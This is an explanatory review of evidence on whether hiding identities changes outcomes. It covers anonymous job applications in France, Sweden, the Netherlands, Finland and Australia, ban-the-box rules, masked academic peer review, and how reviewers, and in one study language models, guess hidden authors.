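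| Candidates with a gap | Capable | Not capable | Chance that one is capable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 5 | 20 | 20% |
| Minority | 20 | 25 | 44% |
| Both groups, names hidden | 25 | 45 | 36% |

With names, the employer interviews the minority candidates who have a gap and rejects the majority candidates who have one. Without names, every candidate with a gap has a 36% chance of being capable, so the employer rejects them all. Forty-five minority candidates lose their interviews, including 20 who could have done the job. No majority candidate is worse off, since the employer was already rejecting those with a gap. Candidates without a gap clear the 40% threshold either way, and if the number of interviews is fixed, they get the ones the minority candidates lost. This resembles the French result, where the average number of interviews stayed the same and the other candidates gained.

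In this example, statistical discrimination helps the applicant only if the employer knows about the obstacles and allows for them. An employer who treats every gap as a sign of laziness would reject the same people with or without their names.

The researchers couldn't test this idea in the 2011 evaluation because they were still analyzing the content of the résumés. The later analysis supports it. J-PAL reports that participating firms gave less weight to interrupted work histories and other negative signals when the candidate came from a minority, and that such interruptions were more common among minority candidates. The two explanations overlap here, because making such allowances is one way of favoring minority candidates. However, the gaps were not randomly assigned, so candidates with interrupted histories may have differed in other ways that employers noticed.

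The loss of context also helps reconcile the trial with the many experiments in which researchers send out identical résumés under different names and find that foreign-sounding names get fewer callbacks. In those experiments the minority applicant has the same work history as everyone else, so employers who see the name have less to excuse. Real applicants' histories differ, partly because of earlier discrimination.

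If employers had lost useful information, they might have hired less suitable people. Behaghel and colleagues found no difference between anonymous and named applications in how often recruits completed their trial period or in how satisfied employers were. With so few hires, the researchers could have detected only a large decline.

### Women and the recruiter's sex

Anonymity made no clear difference to women overall. Their chance of an interview relative to men's rose by 3.5 percentage points, with a 95% range from −5.6 to +12.6. But the effect depended heavily on the recruiter's sex, which the researchers had decided to examine before they saw the data. When a man read named résumés, women had a 1 in 27 chance of an interview and men a 1 in 5 chance. When he read anonymous ones, the chances were 1 in 6 for women and 1 in 13 for men. After adjustment for age, origin and neighborhood, anonymity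 raised women's relative chances by 22.4 points with male recruiters and lowered them by 18.1 points with female recruiters.

The effect extended to hiring. With male recruiters, women's chance of getting the job rose from 1 in 167 to 1 in 17, while men's fell from 1 in 34 to 1 in 59. With female recruiters, the pattern was again reversed.

Behaghel and colleagues conclude that recruiters favor their own sex and that anonymity counteracts this. That probably explains some of the pattern but can't easily explain all of it. If anonymity only removed a preference, male and female recruiters should have made similar choices once names were hidden. Instead, women did about 6 points better than men when the recruiter was a man and about 13 points worse when the recruiter was a woman. Male and female recruiters may have been filling different kinds of jobs. The figures come from a survey that many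 recruiters didn't answer, so the sizes of these effects are much less certain than the contrast between male and female recruiters.

### Results at the interview and after it

Trials elsewhere have produced different results. *Anonymous job applications in Europe* (2012) reviews several, including trials in the Netherlands. The Australian government's behavioral economics team ran an experiment with public servants in 2017.

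| Trial | First stage, with names hidden | Job offer or hiring |
|---|---|---|
| Gothenburg, 2004–2006 | More interviews for women and for applicants of non-Western origin | More offers for women only |
| Netherlands | Gap between minority and majority applicants disappeared | No gap, with or without names |
| Helsinki, 2020 | More interviews for applicants with foreign-sounding names, no clear change for women | Gain for foreign-sounding names persisted |
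| Australia, 2017 | Women less likely to make the shortlist | Not studied, as the job was hypothetical |

In Gothenburg, Åslund and Nordström Skans compared two city districts that hid applicants' identities with one that didn't, using data on 3,529 applicants for 109 jobs. Sex and region of origin affected the chance of an interview in the comparison district, but not where managers had only anonymous forms. Interviewers then saw who the applicants were, and applicants of non-Western origin received no more job offers than before.

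Eurofound cautions that the estimates are too uncertain to show that managers who couldn't discriminate on paper did so in person. The districts also weren't chosen at random but had asked to take part, and staff in the comparison district disliked anonymity because they thought it would hinder their own efforts to recruit a more diverse workforce. If those efforts worked, the study would tend to understate what anonymity did for immigrants.

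The Dutch results suggest a different way for an early gain to disappear. Anonymity removed a bias in who got an interview, but *Anonymous job applications in Europe* reports that minority and majority candidates did equally well at the job offer stage even when employers had seen their names from the start.

IZA's *Anonymous job applications and hiring discrimination*, a review by the economist Ulf Rinne first published in 2014, concludes that anonymity can make access to jobs more equal but can't prevent all forms of discrimination. Whether an early gain in the hiring process lasts probably depends on why the employer was rejecting people. A manager who dislikes immigrants can still turn them down after the interview, while one who passes over unfamiliar names when skimming 30 applications may be quite fair to the few people who get an interview.

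The best evidence of a gain that lasted comes from Helsinki. The city chose 13 job titles, including administrative assistants and youth workers, and made anonymous applications the rule for them from February to December 2020. Kanninen and colleagues compared these jobs with the city's other jobs before and during the pilot. Normally, 4% of applicants with foreign-sounding names got an interview, compared with 8% of those with Finnish-sounding names. The pilot raised the interview chances of applicants with foreign-sounding names by about 5 percentage points relative to the other group, enough to close the gap. The estimated effect on hiring was at least as large.

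This result is encouraging, but the hiring figure is less reliable than the interview figure. The pilot jobs had 2,773 applicants but only 62 recorded hires, and the name of the person hired was missing from the records much more often for these jobs than for others. The share of applicants recorded as hired fell from 4.3% before the pilot to 2.2% during it. When the recorded hiring rate halves for everyone, the percentage-point gap between groups tends to shrink too, even if employers treat the groups as they did before. Some of the apparent gain in hiring could therefore come from incomplete records.

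However, the researchers counted all 99 jobs as part of the pilot, though they could verify anonymity for only 44. If many of the others used ordinary applications, hiding the names may have changed interview rates by more than the 5 points reported.

To explain why foreign-named applicants gained in Helsinki when minority candidates lost in France, Kanninen and colleagues emphasize that individual managers in Helsinki couldn't opt out, so the pilot wasn't limited to those who already favored minority applicants. When the city made anonymity voluntary in 2021, the managers who chose it were younger and more often male and Finnish-speaking than those who didn't. This confirms that a voluntary scheme attracts a particular kind of manager, but it doesn't show whether those managers discriminate more or less than others.

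Helsinki also hid the dates of earlier jobs. A manager who can't see an employment gap doesn't need the context that would excuse it, so the problem in the worked example largely goes away. We can't use the pilot to separate the effect of hiding dates from the effect of making anonymity compulsory, and nobody seems to have tested each on its own.

Managers in the pilot did not appear to choose worse employees. Over their first 11 months, people hired for the pilot jobs earned about 1% more than the comparison would predict and stayed about as long, though both estimates are imprecise. Advertising the jobs as anonymous also changed who applied. Applications rose, and women's share of them increased by about 6 percentage points, while the share from people with foreign-sounding names fell by a statistically insignificant 3 points. Anonymity can thus help one group during selection and another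 by changing who applies.

Christina Hoff Sommers cited the Australian experiment against the orchestra study. More than 2,100 public servants drew up shortlists for a hypothetical senior job. Those who saw applicants' identifying details were 2.9% more likely to shortlist women and 3.2% less likely to shortlist men than those who didn't. Hiding applicants' sex therefore hurt women slightly. But people may be more careful about sex equality in an exercise than when they are choosing a colleague. The experiment also involved no interviews or hires, so we can't tell from it whether women would have lost any jobs.

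### Hiding a criminal record

The French trial hid information about an applicant's group, while many American states and cities have hidden whether an individual has a criminal record. Their "ban the box" rules, named after the box that applicants tick if they have a record, stop employers from asking about convictions on the application form, though employers can usually ask later. Supporters hoped the rules would help people with records get a first hearing and, since Black men are more likely to have a record, narrow the racial gap as well.

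For *Ban the Box, Criminal Records, and Racial Discrimination* (2018), Amanda Agan and Sonja Starr sent about 15,000 fictitious applications from young men to employers in New Jersey and New York City, before and after ban-the-box rules took effect. They randomly varied whether the applicant had a felony conviction and whether his name suggested that he was Black or white. Employers who asked about convictions called back applicants without a conviction 63% more often than those with one.

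Among employers whose application forms had asked about criminal convictions, white applicants received 7% more callbacks than similar Black applicants before rules banned the question and 43% more afterwards. The employers could no longer see who had a conviction, and they appear to have guessed from race.

Suppose an employer wants to avoid applicants with convictions and believes that 10% of white applicants and 30% of Black applicants have one. If the form has a box asking about convictions, a Black applicant who truthfully answers "no" removes the employer's concern. Without the box, the employer assumes a 30% chance that he has a conviction, and a 10% chance for an otherwise identical white applicant. A Black man with a clean record loses the chance to show it, while a white man with a conviction benefits from the employer's low estimate for his group. This can happen even if the employer's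 beliefs are wrong, and Agan and Starr suspect that employers exaggerated the real difference between the groups.

An employer who loses one cue about an applicant makes a guess from the ones that remain, and the guess may hurt people the rule was supposed to help. Similarly, in *"No More Credit Score"* (2016), Robert Clifford and Daniel Shoag found that when American states banned employers from checking applicants' credit histories, employers responded by asking for more education and experience. Clifford and Shoag call this signal substitution.

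Agan and Starr measured only callbacks, so their experiment doesn't show how many Black men lost jobs. Studies of employment have had mixed results. Jennifer Doleac and Benjamin Hansen found that ban-the-box rules reduced employment among young Black men without college degrees, while Stan Veuger and Daniel Shoag found that they helped residents of high-crime neighborhoods. Both could be true, because people with convictions may gain from the rules while people without convictions in the same demographic group lose.

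An employer could try to prevent substitution by hiding the name, address and school as well as the record, much as Helsinki did. That leaves fewer cues to guess from, but it also makes the choice depend more on what is left, which may be a poor guide to the job. Dominique Meurs and Patrick Puhani describe an example from a French civil service examination in *Culture as a Hiring Criterion* (2024). Women who passed it outperformed men with the same examination score during their first year of training. An essay on general culture was the part that put women at a disadvantage, even though the examiners graded it without seeing the candidates' names.

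## Whether hiding authors changes reviewers' verdicts

Academic reviewers, like recruiters, judge written work, but they usually read a whole paper and never interview its authors. In single-blind review they see the authors' names, while double-blind review hides the names and usually the institutions and acknowledgments too. The presentation is otherwise the same, so any change in the verdict should come from reviewers' opinions about who wrote the paper or where they work.

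Most studies of masking examine which authors get better verdicts as a result. Some also test whether two reviewers of the same paper agree, and very few test whether reviewers find more of the paper's mistakes. These outcomes can change independently. For example, masking could shift acceptances from famous authors to unknown ones while reviewers disagreed as often as before and missed the same errors.

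### One paper under different names

The most direct test is to send out the same paper with different names on it. Huber, Inoua and colleagues (2022) did this in *Nobel and novice*, using a finance paper that two of them, Vernon Smith and Sabiou Inoua, had written. Smith was a Nobel laureate in economics, and Inoua was a young researcher who had been his doctoral student. Some reviewers saw only Smith's name, some saw only Inoua's, and some saw no name. According to the news report *Reviewers award higher marks when a paper's author is famous*, Smith had more than 54,000 citations on Google Scholar the year before, and Inoua had 42.

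With Smith's name on the paper, 23% of reviewers recommended rejection. With no name, 48% did, and with Inoua's name, 65%.

Compared with the version that named no author, Smith's name lowered the rejection rate by 25 percentage points and Inoua's raised it by 17. Without that version, Huber and colleagues would have found a 42-point gap between the two names but couldn't have told whether Smith's name helped or Inoua's hurt. Masking should remove both effects, whereas a journal that only stopped favoring laureates would leave the newcomer's 17-point handicap in place.

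The experiment shows that names change verdicts, but not which verdict was right, because nobody knows whether this paper deserved to be rejected. The 48% rejection rate without names isn't necessarily the correct one, since reviewers who see no name may imagine a typical author and judge the paper partly by what they expect from one, much as Phelps's employer falls back on a group average. The experiment also used only one paper and two names, and reviewers may have inferred more from the names than the authors' prominence.

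Smaller differences in status seem to matter much less. In *Weak evidence of country- and institution-related status bias in the peer review*, 899 professors of public health each rated four abstracts. Changing the authors' affiliation from a low-income to a high-income country made the professors more likely to recommend one of the abstracts to a colleague. The results for the other three were inconclusive, and the affiliation had no apparent effect on how strong the professors thought the evidence was.

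*Single versus Double Blind Reviewing at WSDM 2017* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) describes an older and more notorious experiment, in which Peters and Ceci resubmitted twelve papers by prestigious authors to the journals that had published them, using invented names and institutions such as the "Northern Plains Center for Research". Three were recognized. Reviewers rejected eight of the other nine, often citing serious flaws in the methods. Peters and Ceci didn't resubmit any papers under the original names, and a journal that turns down most submissions might well have rejected those too, so the experiment doesn't prove prestige bias, though people often cite it as proof.

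Retraction Watch's *Reviewers may rate papers differently when blinded to authors' identities* (2016) describes a better-controlled version run by Kanu Okike, of Kaiser Moanalua Medical Center in Hawaii, and colleagues. They wrote a fake study of communication and safety during surgery, planted five subtle errors in it, and attributed it to two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons. An orthopedics journal sent the manuscript to 256 reviewers, 119 of whom reviewed it.

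Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of those who didn't, according to Medical Xpress' *Single-blind vs double-blind peer review and effect of author prestige* (2016). The groups had 62 and 57 reviewers, so the 19-point difference has a standard error of about 7.5 points, and the true effect could be anywhere from about 4 to 34 points. Okike's team didn't test a version with obscure authors, so their result corresponds to the 25-point bonus for Smith's name and doesn't measure any penalty for unknown authors.

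### Submissions reviewed with and without names

A single paper cannot show how names affect reviews of typical submissions. At three conferences, researchers collected reviews of every submission both with and without the authors' names. Tomkins and colleagues did this at WSDM, a conference on web search and data mining, and Uchida did it at the neuroscience conference described earlier. *Blinded versus Unblinded Review* (Pleskac, Kyung and colleagues, 2025) reports the third study, from the 2018 meeting of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making.

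| | Tomkins and colleagues | Pleskac and colleagues | Uchida |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submissions | 500 | 530 | 657 |
| What reviewers read | Full papers | 600-word abstracts | Two-page summaries |
| Usual number of reviews with names | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| Usual number of reviews without names | 2 | 3 | 2 |
| How reviewers got their papers | Partly by bidding for them | At random | At random within subfields |

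Tomkins and colleagues found that reviewers who could see names were more likely to recommend papers from well-known sources than reviewers who could not. The odds of a positive recommendation were 1.63 times as high for papers with a famous author, 1.58 times for those from a top university and 2.10 times for those from Google, Microsoft, Yahoo! or Facebook. These increases would raise a 30% chance of a positive recommendation to about 41%, 40% and 47%, respectively. All three estimates are imprecise; the 95% range for famous authors, for example, runs from 1.05 to about 2.5.

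Reviewers who saw authors' names also bid for fewer papers, 19.9 on average compared with 24.9 for those who didn't, and their bids favoured papers from top universities and companies. Some of their reviews may therefore have been more favourable because they had asked for papers by authors whose work they already liked.

*The role of author identities in peer review* notes that other researchers have raised concerns about the experiment's design and methods. One difficulty is how the analysis allows for a paper's quality, which it measures by the average verdict of two masked reviewers. Two such reviewers had a correlation of only 0.38 (0 would mean no agreement beyond chance, and 1 would mean perfect agreement). By the standard formula, the reliability of their average, meaning the share of its variation that reflects something the reviewers agree on, is:

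2 × 0.38 / (1 + 0.38) ≈ 0.55

If famous authors do write better papers, a famous author's paper is probably better than an unknown author's paper with the same average score, because the score misses much of the difference in quality. Unbiased reviewers would then appear to favor famous authors. By a rough calculation, famous authors' papers would have to be about 0.75 standard deviations better for this to explain the whole estimate of 1.63. That is a big gap, so some favoritism probably remains, but 1.63 is likely to overstate it.

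Uchida avoids both problems by assigning papers at random and comparing the scores that named and masked reviewers gave the same submissions. On a scale from 1 to 10, submissions from applicants who were no longer students averaged 6.26 with names and 5.92 without. Students' submissions averaged 5.73 with names and 5.74 without. Showing names therefore raised senior applicants' scores and had almost no effect on students' scores. In Huber's experiment, by contrast, reviewers also judged the paper more harshly when they saw the unknown author's name.

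Students still gained from masking, because they were competing with other applicants for the same places. If the conference had used only the named reviews, students would have been about 12 percentage points less likely to get in than otherwise similar applicants. With only the masked reviews, the gap would have been about 1 percentage point. The gap in scores between the top 20 institutions and the rest also narrowed, from 0.79 to 0.54, but that change could be due to chance. The effect on women was too uncertain to tell whether masking helped or hurt them.

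Pleskac and colleagues found smaller effects that are harder to interpret. Reviewers who saw names favored submissions with senior coauthors, and those whose first author was a PhD student or research scientist rather than a full professor. Compared with masked reviewers, they were also harder on Asian first authors relative to white ones. The result for PhD students is roughly the opposite of Uchida's, although Pleskac's analysis also adjusts for the seniority of the coauthors. Whether a junior name makes reviewers more doubtful or more generous may depend on the field.

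Male first authors got slightly higher ratings under both masked and unmasked review, but the gap was larger under masked review, where submissions with a higher proportion of male coauthors did worse. A masked reviewer can't see an author's sex, so these gaps must come from the submissions themselves, from reviewers' guesses or from chance. The working paper *Blinded versus unblinded review* also suggests that masking may prevent reviewers from making allowances for under-represented groups, much as anonymous résumés seem to have done in France.

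None of these differences is secure. According to the study's supplement, *Single- vs. double-blind review*, the results for race, sex and senior coauthors are no longer statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests. A model in which reviewers responded to authors' traits the same way with or without names predicted the ratings about as well as one that allowed their responses to differ. If the conference's 108 talks had gone to the top-rated submissions, 19 would have had Asian first authors under the named ratings and 29 under the masked ones. Women would have been first authors on 35 talks under the named ratings and 39 under the masked ones, even though the regression suggests that masking slightly favored men.

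### Journals that randomized and venues that switched

A journal can also assign each paper at random to either masked or unmasked review. This shows what happens to real submissions, but it takes many more of them, because papers differ in quality and each is reviewed only one way.

Rebecca Blank ran the classic trial of masked review at the *American Economic Review* from 1987 to 1989, with 1,498 papers. As Tomkins and colleagues summarize it, masking made no significant difference to authors at the best or the weakest institutions. Authors at institutions in between did better when reviewers could see their names, as did those outside academia. Women did slightly better with names hidden, but the difference was not significant. In Uchida's account of the trial, masking most hurt authors just below the top. Uchida's own data show a similar pattern, with scores falling most for institutions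 ranked 6th to 20th, although the differences between the smaller rank groups could be due to chance.

Masking did not hurt the most famous departments, possibly because their papers were often good enough to be accepted anyway and a respectable affiliation helped most when a paper was borderline. Whatever the reason, a trial that compares only the most and least prestigious authors could miss the people whom masking affects most.

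In the largest recent trial, Charles Fox and colleagues randomly assigned around 3,700 papers at the journal *Functional Ecology* to review with or without authors' names over three years. The Publication Plan's *Double blinding in peer review* (2024) reports their conclusion that authors from wealthy countries and those with better English have an advantage when reviewers see names. The journal's editors ended single-blind review as a result. Masking can keep reviewers from judging a paper by its author's name or country, but it doesn't change the English in the manuscript, which may still influence them. The trial also can't easily separate the effect of wealth from that of language, since many authors have both advantages.

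Other venues have switched to masked review and compared results before and after. These studies are cheaper and often larger, but researchers can easily mistake a general trend for an effect of the policy. After the journal *Behavioral Ecology* began hiding authors' names in 2001, it published more papers with women as first authors, and researchers at first credited masking. Others then pointed out the same rise at similar journals that hadn't switched. *The cases for and against double-blind reviews* likewise finds no evidence of a gain for women when it compares the journal with four single-blind ones.

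Whether a study finds an effect from hiding authors can depend as much on the statistical test as on the comparison it makes. The database conference SIGMOD began hiding authors' names from reviewers in 2001. One analysis found no change in how often it accepted papers by senior authors, but a second analysis of the same data, using a more standard test, did find a change.

Proposals to use the Hubble Space Telescope became anonymous in 2018. Women had generally been slightly less successful than men at winning observing time, and in the first anonymous round they were slightly more successful. Few proposals win time, so a handful of awards can reverse such a small gap. Applicants also had to reword their proposals to avoid revealing who they were, so the presentation changed along with the masking.

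Two studies of policy changes are more informative about prestige. *Effect of blinded peer review on abstract acceptance* (2006) used abstracts submitted to the American Heart Association's annual meeting from 2000 to 2004. Reviewers saw names and institutions in the first two years but not afterwards. *The present and future of peer review* reports that when reviewers could see this information, they favored authors from prestigious American institutions and from English-speaking countries.

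The other study covers 156,015 submissions to 57 physics journals at IOP Publishing, which strongly encouraged, but didn't require, authors to hide their names. The journals adopted the policy at different times, so the researchers could compare those that had it with those that didn't yet, which helps rule out a general trend. *Nudging science towards fairer evaluations* reports that prestigious first authors were less likely to hide their names. This makes sense if they expect their names to help them, and it could undermine a voluntary scheme, because reviewers might start to treat a missing name as a sign of an unknown author. An earlier version of the study, *The bias-reducing effect of voluntary anonymization of authors' identities* (Smirnova, Romero and Teplitskiy, 2023), nevertheless concludes that the policy reduced bias.

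The evidence that masking reduces prestigious authors' advantage is fairly strong because it comes from several study designs with different weaknesses. The evidence that masking helps women is much weaker. Tomkins and colleagues pooled their own result with those of earlier studies and found a significant disadvantage for women under single-blind review, but many of the estimates came from before-and-after comparisons like the one at *Behavioral Ecology*.

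### Whether masked reviewers agree with each other

Pleskac and colleagues ranked the submissions by their named ratings and again by their masked ratings, and only 40% of the top submissions appeared on both lists. Two panels working under identical rules would also disagree, so we need to know by how much before we can tell how much of the difference came from masking.

Uchida's data give a rough idea. Two reviewers of the same paper had a correlation of 0.26 when both saw the names and 0.23 when neither did. If we assume 0.25 for Pleskac's reviewers, the average ratings of two separate panels of three would have a correlation of:

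3 × 0.25 / (1 + 2 × 0.25) = 0.50

If ratings roughly follow a bell curve, two such panels, each choosing the best 108 of 530 submissions, would share about 44% of their choices, compared with 20% if they chose at random. On this estimate, ordinary noise alone would leave about 56% of each panel's choices off the other's list. The observed figure was 60%, so hiding names added very little to the disagreement.

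The answer depends on a correlation taken from a different conference. If the correlation between Pleskac's reviewers had been higher, at 0.35, two identical panels would share about 51% of their choices, and masking could account for roughly 11 percentage points of the disagreement, though noise would still account for most of it. For comparison, the machine learning conference NIPS sent some papers through two parallel committees, and the results implied that a second committee would have accepted between 38% and 64% of the same papers.

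Pleskac reached the same view. "Our biggest surprise was the noise", he said in *Does Hiding Author Names Make Science Fairer?* (2025), a press release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. Differences between reviewers were by far the strongest effect in the study, whether or not the reviewers saw authors' names.

At Uchida's conference, masking made no significant difference to how closely reviewers agreed (the two correlations were 0.26 and 0.23). Tomkins and colleagues report the correlation only for masked reviewers, so we can't tell whether the same was true at WSDM.

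If masking reduced agreement between reviewers, that wouldn't necessarily mean they were judging papers less accurately. Reviewers who share a preference for famous authors will agree partly because of that preference. Suppose that each rating is the sum of the paper's quality, with a variance of 1, and the reviewer's own noise, with a variance of 3. Two masked reviewers' ratings then have a correlation of 1/4, or 0.25. If names add a prestige bonus that both reviewers apply, with a variance of 0.2 and no connection to quality, the correlation rises to 1.2/4.2, or about 0.29. But the correlation between a single rating and the paper's quality falls from 0.50 to 0.49, so hiding the names would make each rating slightly more accurate despite the lower agreement. If prestige were correlated with quality, showing names could improve both agreement and accuracy.

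### Fairer verdicts and more accurate ones

Masking makes review fairer if the same paper gets the same verdict whoever wrote it, and more accurate if verdicts match the quality of the papers more closely. A lottery would be perfectly fair in this sense, but it wouldn't help an editor identify good papers.

In a survey with 173 responses, members of the Society for Judgment and Decision Making rated double-blind review about 1.3 standard deviations higher for fairness than single-blind review, although experienced reviewers saw less of a difference. It is harder to tell whether double-blind review is also more accurate, because researchers need some later measure of how good each paper was.

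Uchida found that the two systems would have accepted about equally good papers, as measured by later citations and publication. The data rule out an average difference of more than about 5 citations. Pleskac and colleagues found that 276 of their 530 submissions had appeared in a peer-reviewed journal by March 2025, and that the two kinds of rating predicted publication about equally well.

Both measures depend partly on the author's name. Other researchers may cite a paper because its author is famous, and a journal with single-blind review may accept it for the same reason. That should have made reviewers who saw names look better at spotting successful papers than they were. They still had no clear advantage, which makes it less likely that masking deprived these conferences of useful information.

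A conference organizer could reasonably care about the quality of talks as well as papers. In a second experiment, Uchida asked reviewers to predict how each submission would turn out, and found that much of the bonus for senior applicants came from an expectation that they would give better talks. But when Pleskac and colleagues sent observers to rate the talks at their own conference, neither authors' characteristics nor reviewers' ratings predicted which talks were good. The observers could rate only accepted talks, so the study would have missed a difference between those and the rejected submissions.

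There is much less evidence on whether masked reviewers find more mistakes. Okike's is the only experiment above that counted them. The team had predicted that famous names would make reviewers less likely to spot the planted errors, according to the trial's registration in MedPath's *Testing authorship bias peer review*, but they found no difference. However, reviewers in both groups caught fewer than one of the five errors on average, according to the American Council on Science and Health's *Bias Found; Prestigious Scientists Publish Papers More Easily*, so there was little room for a difference to show. Errors that about half of reviewers catch would have made a better test.

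Other studies have used looser measures of how carefully reviewers work. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* reports a randomized trial in which masked reviews averaged 3.5 out of 5 for quality and unmasked reviews averaged 3.1. *The role of author identities in peer review* cites another randomized trial that found no difference. At WSDM, reviews averaged 2,073 characters when reviewers could see authors' names and 2,061 when they couldn't. This suggests that reviewers put in about the same effort, though a long review can still miss an error.

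Okike's reviewers also rated the same methods more highly when they saw the famous names. Masked reviewers were more likely to reject the flawed manuscript, but apparently not because they noticed more of its flaws, since both groups found about the same number of errors. The same severity would also have made them more likely to reject a sound manuscript.

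## How evaluators guess a hidden source

Orchestras kept no record of jurors' guesses about who was playing, but many journals, conferences and funders have asked reviewers to guess whose work they were reviewing. *The effects of blinding on the quality of peer review* describes a trial in which researchers sent 127 manuscripts to two reviewers each and removed the names and institutions from one copy. Masking succeeded for 73% of the reviewers who got that copy. *Blind Peer Review by Academic Journals* (Largent and Snodgrass, 2016) reports that this figure is for the institution and that the figure for the authors' names was 76%. Across the journals it surveys, success rates range from 53% to 79%.

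Some of that range comes from how each study counted. At the *American Journal of Public Health*, reviewers claimed to know the author or institution in 47% of cases, and 84% of those claims were right. Masking therefore failed in 47% of cases if every claim counts, but in 39% if only correct claims do. At six psychology journals, 35.6% of reviewers correctly named an author. The figure fell to 25.7% after excluding manuscripts that revealed the author, for example because staff had left the title page on or the text mentioned "our earlier work".

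### Guesses, correct guesses and changed verdicts

A re-identification rate combines how often reviewers make a guess with how often their guesses are right. It doesn't show how often a guess changes the verdict, which matters most for fairness and is much harder to measure.

Three studies recorded guesses in enough detail to separate the first two. *Effectiveness of Anonymization in Double-Blind Review* (Le Goues, Brun and colleagues, 2017) used reviews from three software conferences, ASE, OOPSLA and PLDI. The review form asked reviewers whether they thought they knew any of the authors and, if so, whom. A guess counted as right if it named at least one author.

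*An experimental test of the effects of redacting grant applicant identifiers* (Nakamura, Mann and colleagues, 2021) describes an experiment that the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) ran with 1,200 real grant applications. Staff spent two to eight hours on each application removing signs of who the applicant was and where they worked. Three reviewers then read the redacted version and three others read the original.

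At Google, engineers must have a colleague approve their code changes. In *Engineering Impacts of Anonymous Author Code Review*, Murphy-Hill, Dicker and colleagues gave 300 engineers a browser extension that hid the author's name, and asked them after they approved each change to guess who wrote it. Most of the reviews were ordinary ones, which usually go to someone on the author's own team. Others were "readability" reviews, in which a randomly assigned engineer checks that the code follows good practice for its programming language.

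The table also includes the *American Economic Review* trial from the previous section, using figures from Largent and Snodgrass.

| Setting | Reviews with a guess | Guesses that were right | Reviews with a right guess |
|---|---|---|---|
| ASE 2016 | 13.6% | 72% | 9.8% |
| OOPSLA 2016 | 30.0% | 85% | 25.6% |
| PLDI 2016 | 25.7% | 74% | 19.1% |
| NIH, redacted applications | 27.7% | 78% | 21.6% |
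| *American Economic Review* | 50.9% | 90% | 45.6% |
| Google, ordinary reviews | 78.7% | 97% | 76.6% |
| Google, readability reviews | 4.9% | 92% | 4.6% |

Reviewers who guess are usually right, so most of the variation in the last column comes from how often they guess. But they choose when to guess, and would probably do worse if they had to name an author every time. At the software conferences, self-described experts guessed more often than other reviewers but were generally no more accurate. Some reviewers may also have suspected an author without reporting it, so the true rates could be somewhat higher.

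The two Google rates differ so much because a teammate often knows what the author has been working on, while a readability reviewer comes from a queue that can contain hundreds of people. An organization can therefore make authors harder to identify by choosing reviewers who don't know them, but in a small research field those reviewers may also know less about the subject.

Having several reviewers also makes it more likely that at least one will identify a paper's authors. At OOPSLA, 25.6% of reviews contained a correct guess, but 50% of papers had at least one reviewer who guessed correctly. If correct guesses had been spread evenly, about 62% of papers would have had such a reviewer, so some papers must be much easier to identify than others. At PLDI, 13% of the papers accounted for 40% of the guesses. Le Goues and colleagues, who ran the reviewing at these conferences and support masking,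 conclude that masking is imperfect but fairly effective, and that anonymizing a few papers better would prevent many guesses.

Guesses about an applicant's group need a different baseline. Reviewers of redacted NIH applications who guessed the applicant's race were right 70% of the time, but two-thirds of the applicants were white, so a reviewer who always guessed "white" would have been right about 67% of the time. The guesses of "Black" show more clearly that the redacted applications still revealed some information about race. Reviewers guessed "Black" in 28% of reviews of Black applicants' redacted applications and 2% of reviews of white applicants'. With names showing, they recognized 58% of Black applicants as Black.

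None of these studies can show directly how often a guess changed a verdict, because nobody assigned the guesses at random. At ASE, acceptance rates were between 21% and 23% whether or not reviewers guessed. At PLDI, the committee accepted 6.8% of papers with no guesses, 22.3% of papers with at least one right guess and 25.0% of papers with only wrong guesses. Recognizing the true author can't explain the success of papers with only wrong guesses. Perhaps reviewers favored papers they believed came from someone they knew, whether or not they were right. Le Goues and colleagues suggest instead that reviewers who liked a paper were more likely to attribute it to a known researcher. The comparison is rough, because only about 44 PLDI papers had nothing but wrong guesses.

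The order of events also makes the NIH data hard to interpret. Reviewers who guessed that an applicant's institution received little NIH funding gave scores about 0.45 points worse on a nine-point scale, after adjustment for the institution's actual funding. But they guessed after scoring the application, so a weak application may have led them to assume that the institution received little funding.

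Unsuccessful masking can also make a study understate what masking does. In the NIH experiment, redaction worsened white applicants' scores by 0.16 points and Black applicants' by 0.04, a difference of 0.12 that was not statistically significant. Suppose that the 21.6% of reviewers who identified the applicant scored as if nobody had redacted anything. Complete masking would then have produced a difference of:

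0.12 / (1 − 0.216) ≈ 0.15

Nakamura and colleagues checked this by dropping the reviews with a correct guess, and the estimates barely changed. The check is weak because the expected change was only 0.03 points, while the 95% range for the original estimate is 0.34 points wide. Correct guesses are a bigger concern in the *American Economic Review* trial, where reviewers identified 45.6% of the authors. If those reviewers judged as though they had seen the names, the trial measured only a little over half of the effect of complete masking.

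Applicants had written for reviewers who would know who they were, so a leading expert in a technique may have relied on their name instead of describing the method in detail. White applicants' scores may therefore have fallen after redaction because reviewers lost useful context, stopped giving credit for reputation, or both.

Murphy-Hill and colleagues didn't measure bias. They chose not to compare reviews in which engineers recognized the author with reviews in which they didn't, because the two kinds differed too much in other ways.

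### What gives an author away

Reviewers can often guess the author from the topic alone. Reviewers at ASE cited the topic as the basis for a guess 75 times, and an obvious reference to the authors' earlier work, data or code 31 times. They had seen a draft in 21 cases and a talk in three. At Google, reviewers identified the author from the part of the code being changed, or the nature of the change, in 53% of reports. In another 24%, the author and reviewer had been in touch, usually because the author had contacted the reviewer.

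Authors can avoid phrases such as "our earlier work", but their reference lists may still identify them. Largent and Snodgrass describe a 2003 program that predicted who wrote physics papers from the citations alone. It was right 45% of the time, and 85% of the time for authors with at least 100 earlier publications. Research topics are harder to disguise. *Racial inequity in grant funding from the US National Institutes of Health* argues that anonymous grant applications will remain recognizable because scientists work in narrow areas, where the preliminary data and study design point to a particular laboratory.

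Many authors also post a preprint, a version that goes online before a journal reviews it. In a 2011 study of 32 economics manuscripts, people with a search engine took about half a minute to find the author of a working paper, and at most about a minute for a conference paper. A reviewer can also come across the authors' names by accident while checking related work.

### Attribution by language models

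A language model can guess the author for a reviewer who wouldn't bother to search. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review*, Gloire and Mitra (2026) gave models only a paper's title and abstract and a list of five possible authors, one of them the true author. The papers came out after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't have memorized who wrote them. One model ranked the true author first 42% of the time. Twenty graduate researchers who did the same task with machine learning papers did so 11% of the time.

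The model did about twice as well as random guessing, which would have been right 20% of the time. Gloire and Mitra present this as a nearly fourfold improvement over people, but the researchers did worse than chance, possibly because the wrong candidates were better known, or otherwise more plausible, than the true author.

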